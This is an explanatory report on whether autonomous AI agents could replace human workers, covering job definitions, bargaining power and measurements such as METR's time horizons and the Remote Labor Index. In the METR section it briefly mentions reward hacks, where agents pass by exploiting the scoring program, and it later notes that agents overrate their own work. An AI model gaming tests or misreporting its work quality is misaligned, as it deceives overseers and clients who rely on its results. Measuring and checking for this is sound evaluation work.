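# Autonomous AI agents as replacements for human workers, and what that would do to human economic leverage

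## What would it mean for an AI agent to be a worker?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps, using tools such as a computer, to reach a goal someone has set. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers' questions and compile research. Economists and AI researchers have begun to ask what would happen if agents did people's jobs instead of helping with them. Employers and governments would then need less human labour. People could lose income, along with the bargaining power and perhaps the political influence that come from doing work others depend on.

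The fullest version of an AI agent as a worker is the full-replacement scenario, in which agents finish long-horizon tasks across most kinds of work, with almost no human support, to an acceptable standard and for less than a person costs. A long-horizon task is one connected piece of work that would take a skilled person many hours, days or longer, and that nobody can split into independent parts. No agent on sale in December 2026 meets all these conditions. An exact definition is still useful because people who argue about AI and work often have different futures in mind. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces many of the disagreements among economists to whether they assume that AI will eventually do nearly all valuable tasks more cheaply than people.

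### Tools, assistants and agents

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that the term covers programs that merely call a tool, programs that pursue an objective over many steps and programs that adapt over time. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) uses a literature search to show how agents differ from ordinary software. An economist who uses Google Scholar gets a list of papers and does the reasoning alone. Google's Deep Research agent takes a request in plain language, searches the web, evaluates what it finds, searches again and delivers a report.

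A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when it is connected to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory and runs its loop of actions. The scaffold passes the model the goal, a list of available tools and a record of events so far. The model produces a request, say to open a spreadsheet. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it. One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* describes Claude Cowork, a product for office work in which the tools include the user's own files and applications. If there is no ready-made connection to a program, the agent operates the mouse and keyboard.

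How much a person still has to do is separate from how good the agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement, and sets out five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper illustrates the levels with one request, for help in understanding what generative AI has done to the American economy, and keeps the model and its tools the same throughout. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand while the user does all the planning, so the agent is a tool that speeds up a person. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis. A consultant leaves the work to the agent but comments on its plan and drafts. In both cases the agent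 is an assistant that needs steering. An agent with a whole job would be at the far end of the scale, where the user approves a few decisions or only watches.

Developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. They can make a strong agent ask before every action or let a weak one run unattended, so an agent that runs unsupervised may still need supervision.

### A bookkeeper's month

Whether an agent could hold a job depends on what a job is. The International Labour Organization defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs for an employer or in self-employment, and Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, reproduces this definition. An occupation is broader. Eurostat's *International standard classification of occupations (ISCO)* (2024) describes an international system that groups jobs by their tasks and duties, and the American database O*NET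 OnLine, in *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, puts account clerks, accounting technicians and accounts payable specialists in one occupation. A task is one piece of work with a recognisable finish, such as reconciling a firm's records with its bank statement. A project is a group of connected tasks that lead to one result.

According to Athens Tech's *Accounting* (2021), a college catalogue, a bookkeeper in a small business is often responsible for some or all of the accounts, and may also run the payroll, make purchases, prepare invoices and track overdue bills. A bookkeeper at a plumbing supplier with a dozen staff, for example, might do all of this. On the 3rd she enters the week's invoices. On the 9th a payment of $1,840 arrives that matches no invoice, and she recognises a customer who always pays two bills together and subtracts the delivery charge. On the 16th another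 customer is sixty days late, but she holds back the reminder because the owner is about to sign a large order with that customer. Payroll falls on the 25th, and a new driver's tax form is missing, so she rings the warehouse. At the end of the month she takes on the project of closing the books. When the owner asks why the margin has shrunk, she remembers that a supplier changed its prices in March.

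An agent might do every task on that list if somebody described each one fully. But much of the job is noticing that a task needs doing, knowing which facts bear on it, and dealing with the consequences of earlier entries. An invoice recorded in the wrong account on the 3rd distorts the report on the 31st. If a month has 400 entries and an agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it will make four errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month with none is 0.99^400, or about 2%. Human bookkeepers make mistakes too, and they reconcile the accounts to catch them. Finding and fixing errors is therefore part of the job, and scoring an agent on separate tasks doesn't measure it.

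Some of the bookkeeper's knowledge is not written down. The programming blogger ezyang (2026) imagines an agent that learns such things as a new engineer would, by reading code, talking to people and seeing projects through, but notes that it would often learn no faster than a person, because nobody gains experience of launching a feature until they have launched one. The agent also needs colleagues to cooperate. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that staff there dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would gladly do for the coworker. This is one executive's anecdote, but an agent doing the bookkeeper's job would make the same kind of request when it called the warehouse.

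### Five conditions

The scenario requires agents that can do long tasks and most kinds of work, to a good standard, with little human support and at low cost, all at once. If an agent can only stay on track for an hour, a person has to divide a month's work into hour-long tasks and combine the results. Breadth matters so much to the argument about leverage because people can move to work that agents can't do. If agents could keep books for years but do nothing else, bookkeepers would lose their occupation and look for other work, probably at some loss, and most other people would keep their jobs. "Most kinds of work" also includes physical work, for which agents would need robots.

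Quality means the standard that an employer or client would accept from a paid person, which is below perfection. Human support means everything people do to keep the agent going, including writing its instructions, answering its questions and correcting its output. This work is easy to overlook because colleagues who have other jobs often do it.

The cost of an agent also includes the time people spend supervising it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median pay of American bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks at $49,210 a year in May 2024, or about $4,100 a month before the employer's other expenses. Suppose an agent doing this work cost $300 a month in computing, and an accountant paid $50 an hour spent eighty hours a month checking and correcting its output. The total would be $4,300 a month, so the firm would save little or nothing by replacing the bookkeeper.

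To replace a worker, a single agent has to meet all five conditions in the same set-up. A developer can often raise quality by adding computing power or human review, but doing so also raises the cost or the amount of support the agent needs. Five demonstrations that each met one condition with a different set-up would therefore not show that an agent can replace a worker.

### Where the idea came from

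Later writers kept returning to a comparison between workers and horses made by Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that the human role as the most important factor in production would shrink, just as the role of horses in farming shrank and then disappeared with the arrival of tractors. He had explained why a year earlier, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). Older machines had displaced muscle, but electronics was taking over functions of the human nervous system, in services as well as in factories. Leontief therefore thought that past recoveries of employment were no longer a reliable guide.

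Four decades after Leontief compared workers to farm horses, the analogy has not come true even in bookkeeping, an occupation highly exposed to computers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that bookkeeping employment will fall 6% between 2024 and 2034, a far smaller decline than that of the farm horse. Leontief may have been wrong, or he may have been early. His argument depends on machines that take over nearly all mental work, which the computers of 1983 did not do.

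AI companies later made such machines an explicit aim. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers autonomy, quality and breadth but not cost, so a system could meet it and still be too expensive for any employer to use. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the company's mission in April 2026, keeping the goal that AGI should benefit all of humanity but leaving out this definition.

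In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, compared the chatbots of the time to a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that they lacked the background a new colleague absorbs in the first month, couldn't use a computer as people do, and couldn't think for long. Assuming that a person's inner monologue runs at 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, he estimated that a chatbot could usefully think for the equivalent of a few minutes, while a large project takes months. He argued that fixing all three problems would produce a "drop-in remote worker", which a company would onboard like a new hire and leave to work on a big project for weeks. Aschenbrenner expected this by about 2027, with large error bars. His claim is narrower than the full-replacement scenario because it covers only jobs that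 people can do remotely, which include bookkeeping but not driving.

### What kind of labour an agent is

An AI agent would be a strange kind of employee. A firm that hires a good bookkeeper gets one person for forty hours a week, but a firm with one agent that can keep books can run as many copies at once as its chips and electricity allow, and switch them off without notice or severance. Training improves every copy at once, and a flaw in the model appears in all of them. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, add that agents have no wage floor. An agent's owner only has to cover its running costs, not a person's living expenses.

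Chiu and colleagues built a simulated market to study how working in parallel affects competition among agents. A hundred agents, following random rules, bid for jobs and built up reputations. When agents could take many jobs at once, the best-rated took a disproportionate share, and with only one type of skill a single agent could dominate the market. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 for a single winner, fell from 0.70 with one type of skill to 0.24 with 64. Such simple bidders are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real market, but the mechanism is plain. The best human bookkeeper in town runs out of hours, so rivals get the remaining clients, whereas an agent working in parallel could take many of those clients too.

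It is also uncertain whether agents would take over jobs as they are now organised. Aschenbrenner thought the drop-in worker would spread fast because firms would not have to change their routines. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to begin that way, then to shift people towards judgement and oversight, and finally to rebuild whole processes around agents. In that last stage, a person's job can disappear without any single agent taking it over. The plumbing supplier, for example, might have no bookkeeper, human or AI, only software that settles accounts with its customers' software.

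### Pay, bargaining and leverage

Economists tie a worker's pay to marginal product, the extra output an employer gains from one more unit of an input, such as an hour of work. An employer who pays more than that loses money on the hour, and competition from other employers makes it hard to pay much less. Marginal product is easy to confuse with output per worker. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) illustrates the difference with telephone exchanges. As automatic switching reduced the number of operators from thousands to a few dozen, calls per operator soared, and the figure would become infinite once the last operator was dismissed. The harvest per horse also rose as tractors replaced horses. But a horse's marginal product was by then very small, because a farmer who sold one more horse could use a tractor instead and lose almost no output.

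A substitute is an input that takes another's place and lowers its marginal product, as the tractor did with the horse. A complement makes another input more valuable, as a good ledger program does for a bookkeeper who also gives advice. An AI agent can substitute for the bookkeeper's data entry and complement her judgement, and the change in her pay depends on which effect is larger. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* treats AI as a complement, predicting that people will matter more as it improves because they set direction and decide what is worth doing. In the full-replacement scenario, agents can do most of this directing and deciding too.

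The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. It can fall even when pay rises. If an economy earns 100 and pays workers 60, the labour share is 60%. If income then doubles to 200 and pay rises to 80, workers earn a third more, but their share drops to 40%. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI could move earnings from workers to the owners of capital, such as shareholders in the firms that build or use it.

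Bargaining depends on each side's outside option, which is what that side gets if there is no agreement. If the bookkeeper could earn $3,900 a month at another firm, and her employer could get the same work from someone else for $4,300, her pay will settle between the two. An agent that did the job equally well for $4,000 would lower the upper limit to $4,000, which could reduce her pay even if her employer never used the agent.

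Economic leverage is the power people have over employers and states that need their work. It has three parts. The first is the pay one person can command, which depends on marginal product and outside options. The second is a group's power to withhold its work, which can be large even when each member is easy to replace. A hospital can fill one nurse's position, for example, but has to close wards if all its nurses walk out. The third is the state's need for people as workers who keep the country running, as taxpayers and as soldiers. These parts can differ in strength, as when a government at war depends completely on conscripts it pays very little.

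Leontief did not think people would share the fate of the horses. He wrote in 1979 that people can reason and, in a democracy, vote, so they could choose a shorter working week and public support for family incomes. His solution relies on political power to make up for lost economic power, so it fails if people's political power depends on their economic power.

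## How long a task can an agent finish alone?

Of the five conditions an agent must meet to replace a worker, researchers have measured the length of task it can finish alone most carefully. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures this as a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. People often repost METR's chart of these horizons on X and suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR doesn't interpret the chart that way because of how it takes the measurements.

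### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The easiest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies to make it run thirty times faster takes eight hours. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

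METR then hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on the tasks, giving them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the professionals earned extra for speed or success and had to stop after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR excludes failed attempts, although on all but the very short tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Where METR has no usable human time, a researcher or outside expert estimates one.

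Next, the agents try every task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's record. The curve slopes from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

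p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h and β are the values that best fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR writes the same curve with logarithms, as σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by the same factor.

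Solving for t gives a horizon of h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β) at any success rate p. At 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent can also run for days on a task it will never finish.

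### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds, and that of o3, from April 2025, at 110 minutes. Between those dates, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). Judging by transcripts of unsuccessful runs, one reason may be that newer models repeat failed actions less often. GPT-4 did so in 12 of 31 such runs, and the later model o1 in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early.

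In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including twice as many that take eight hours or more as the previous version. On this suite the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days counting only models since 2024. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some of them by 20%. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

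The interval is so wide because the test had few tasks that the model couldn't solve. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes and four reliably, according to Cotra's post. With so few failures among the long tasks, results on a handful of tasks can move the estimate by hours. When METR removed the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that its suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

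On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The human completion times for these tasks are mostly estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

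| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
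| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | | Faisal |

*The estimates for GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 use Time Horizon 1.1 before the March 2026 correction.*

The growth rate is more certain than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would raise or lower all the models' horizons together, so it would have little effect on the growth rate. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

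METR's own check suggests that it may overestimate the time horizons of the strongest models. It found that 80% of its estimated task lengths fall within a factor of four of the true length. Some tasks rank among the longest only because someone overestimated their length, and an agent that solves them gets too much credit. Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

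Doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the trend since 2023 overstates progress. But the horizon kept growing at a similar pace afterwards, from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about twelve for Opus 4.6 a year later, a doubling every three to four months.

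### Reliability

A plumbing supplier would not keep a bookkeeper who closed the books correctly every other month, so the 50% horizon overstates what an employer could hand over. To see by how much, one needs a model of how failures accumulate. The philosopher Toby Ord examined a simple one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

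p(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

The calculation is the same as for the bookkeeper's 400 entries, but with minutes in place of entries. An agent with a 50% horizon of h has probability p of finishing a task of length t = h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, its 80% horizon is 16 × 0.322, or about 5 hours, and its 99% horizon is 16 × 0.0145 hours, or about 14 minutes.

The 80% horizons that METR measured are shorter than Ord's model predicts. In the model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found it was a quarter to a sixth. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR measured 1 hour 10 minutes. For GPT-5.2, which has a 50% horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes, the model predicts a little over 2 hours, but METR measured 55 minutes.

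METR's choice of curve accounts for part of this difference. Strong models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the logistic curve can only fit those failures by becoming shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. The 50% horizon is then about four times the 80% horizon, fairly close to Ord's ratio of three.

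Failures are also less random than a constant risk per minute implies. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were which could assign only those the agent always passes and get a success rate much higher than 50%. This helps a firm that uses an agent alongside staff, but not one that gives the agent the whole job, because the agent then also has to do the tasks it always fails.

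Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR says that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could determine the result. For Opus 4.6, Ord's model gives about 10 minutes, while METR's curve, extended far beyond its intended use, gives about 20 seconds. METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow about as fast as the others, because in the original paper the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

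### When would the horizon reach a month?

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times the 16 hours measured for Mythos Preview in May 2026. That is 3.4 doublings, which would take about 15 months at 4.3 months each, so the 50% horizon would reach a month in the summer of 2027. The newer figures give a similar date. Starting from a 40-hour week in November 2026, a month is 2.1 doublings away, or between seven and eight months at 3.6 months each.

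Using the slower trend, Kwa and colleagues projected that agents would reach a month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Later forecasters have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Less than two months later she called her software forecasts much too conservative. The reported horizon of a working week is close to the top of her range.

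An agent with a 50% horizon of one month would still fail about half of its month-long tasks. If the 80% horizon stays ten times shorter, as it was for Opus 4.6, it would reach a month 3.3 doublings later, or after about another 14 months. As long as the trend holds, any other tenfold shortfall would also mean a delay of a little over a year.

The trend might not hold. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the statistical model doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth is only an observed pattern, and no theory guarantees another four doublings. Time Horizon 1.1 contained no task longer than 30 hours, and the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found at 2 to 30 minutes suggests that difficulty can rise faster at some task lengths than at others. Month-long work might be unusually hard for agents, or unusually easy.

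Another reason for caution is that AI companies have relied on reinforcement learning for the recent gains. In this kind of training, a model practises on tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the early 2026 update, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not arrived by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

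### AI that speeds up AI research

The extrapolation could also underestimate progress if AI speeds up AI research. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

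Outsiders can check little of this. The published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers' labour would have to be for models to improve twice as fast. She did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Models improve both because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If the growth in computing power hasn't changed, methods must be improving two to three times as fast for the total pace to double. Finding better methods takes both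 researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at a faster pace, so she raises her estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

Cotra stresses that the figure is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, it would need to be only about 2.7 to 4.8 times as productive to make methods advance two to three times as fast, before allowing for easy discoveries running out. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments is not yet holding research back severely, though he thinks such a shortage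 could still appear later.

The time-horizon series doesn't show an obvious doubling of pace. At the start of 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days (about 2.9 months), shorter than the 3.6 months reported in November. This is weak evidence against the assessment, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and Anthropic's internal models may be ahead of the public ones. Even if the assessment is right, it describes Anthropic researchers who get far more done with AI and still have their jobs.

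### Well-defined tasks and real jobs

METR says an 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its three reasons concern context, subject matter and how tidy the tasks are.

The people METR times are new to the project, so they are more like new hires or freelancers than established employees. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. By that ratio, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours of work for an insider, such as the bookkeeper who knows which customer subtracts the delivery charge. If the horizon doubled every 4.3 months, agents would need another 10 to 18 months to handle tasks that take an insider 16 hours.

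Subject matter could make a larger difference. In a follow-up study of other domains, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons in some kind of office work were 100 times shorter than in software, an agent with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only about 10 minutes in that work. At the same growth rate, that work would be about 29 months behind software. An attempt to apply the method to freelance projects failed, however.

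The third reason is that METR's tasks are much cleaner than most jobs. Each has complete instructions and a result that software can score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that agents also do substantially worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work instead of whether it passes an automatic test.

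The November update included more work that software can't score. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its research, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. They still rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar"; a year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. There are too few of these tasks to fit a trend.

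How much the three shortfalls matter depends on how fast the length of task agents can finish is growing in messy work. If it is growing as fast as in software, the shortfalls delay the day when agents can do long jobs, perhaps by a few years. If it is growing more slowly, the gap between the task lengths on the chart and those agents can manage in the workplace will keep widening. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends in the messier and cleaner halves of their tasks, which supports the first possibility, but even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

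Naam (2026) argues for the second view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. Faisal reports that Naam found an 80% horizon on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted.

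Naam's multiples probably exaggerate the error in METR's own measurements. He compares the companies' data with horizons that others inferred from a general index of AI capabilities, whereas METR's last direct 80% figure for Opus 4.6 was 70 minutes. If the companies timed their tasks by how long an insider would need, the context gap alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. But a constant gap would not slow the growth. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, though OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original suite.

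## How much paid work can agents deliver to a client's standard?

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a program usually checks whether an agent has passed. A client who commissions a logo or a floor plan applies a less exact test: whether the work is good enough to pay for. The Remote Labor Index applies that test to agents' work on 240 freelance projects that human professionals have already completed. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3% in November 2026.

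### How the index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) with Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers. The researchers hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They kept 240 of 550 candidate projects, covering 23 fields, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production, data analysis and game development. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. The whole set is worth $143,991, or a little over $20 per hour of human work.

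An agent gets the brief and any files that came with it, such as a voice recording or a scanned plan. It has to return finished work with no client to consult. Three people then compare its files with the professional's and judge whether the agent's version meets the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

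Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. Judging the project as a whole avoids this problem and relies more on the judges, who spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable. In the first round the judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about as often, because both would reject nearly everything. The figure is therefore weak evidence that people judge borderline work consistently, and agents now produce much more of it. As a safeguard, the researchers audited every AI deliverable that the judges had accepted.

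Some of the progress since 2025 comes from better tools and bigger budgets as well as better models. At the launch, each agent had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July 2026, the budget was $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more per token, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents also had up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and, when a task needed it, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent opened the first agent's files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, and the first agent revised until this critic accepted the work or the money ran out. The researchers added this loop because agents tend to overrate their own work. The Center plans to study how much the spending affects the results.

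### From 6 projects to 99

| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (in Claude Cowork) | 4.17% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
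| By November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.92% | 43 | Scale Labs |
| By November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.83% | 50 | Scale Labs |
| By November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 | Scale Labs |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

*The numbers of accepted projects follow from the percentages, taking 240 as the total.*

Fable 5 has two published scores. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave 16.1% in early July, and the Center and Scale Labs now give 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges could assess only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, so a score of 16.1% means they had accepted 35. The newer score fits 38 accepted out of 240. Most likely the judges assessed the missing 22 projects once access returned, and accepted three of them.

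Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, more than double Fable 5.1's result. The page's figures for the three models ranked just below it match those on Scale Labs' leaderboard. The gain may be due to better visual and spatial skills. In other tests on the page, the score for reading charts rose from 44.8% for Fable 5.1 to 73.4% for Fable 5.2, and the score for controlling simulated robots rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, so Fable 5.2 is probably much better at visual and spatial work. The Remote Labor Index contains a lot of this work, and Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the early failures to agents that couldn't check what they had drawn or built.

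With only 240 projects, the score of 41.3% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by one project.

The best score has doubled about every three months, but from 41.3% it can double only once more. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, warns against projecting that pace forward and against reading 41.3% as a share of the world's jobs. The odds of success (accepted projects divided by rejected ones) are easier to extrapolate because they have no ceiling. They rose from 0.026 to 0.70 in a little over a year. If they kept growing at that rate, the best score would pass 90% in late summer 2027, or in early 2028 if Fable 5.2 is excluded from the calculation. Both dates assume the remaining projects are no harder than those agents have already completed, which may well be wrong.

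The automation rate also counts a $50 job and a $10,000 job equally. In the first round, Manus completed six projects worth a total of $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of the set. None of the early agents completed any of the most expensive projects.

### An accepted web page and a rejected ring

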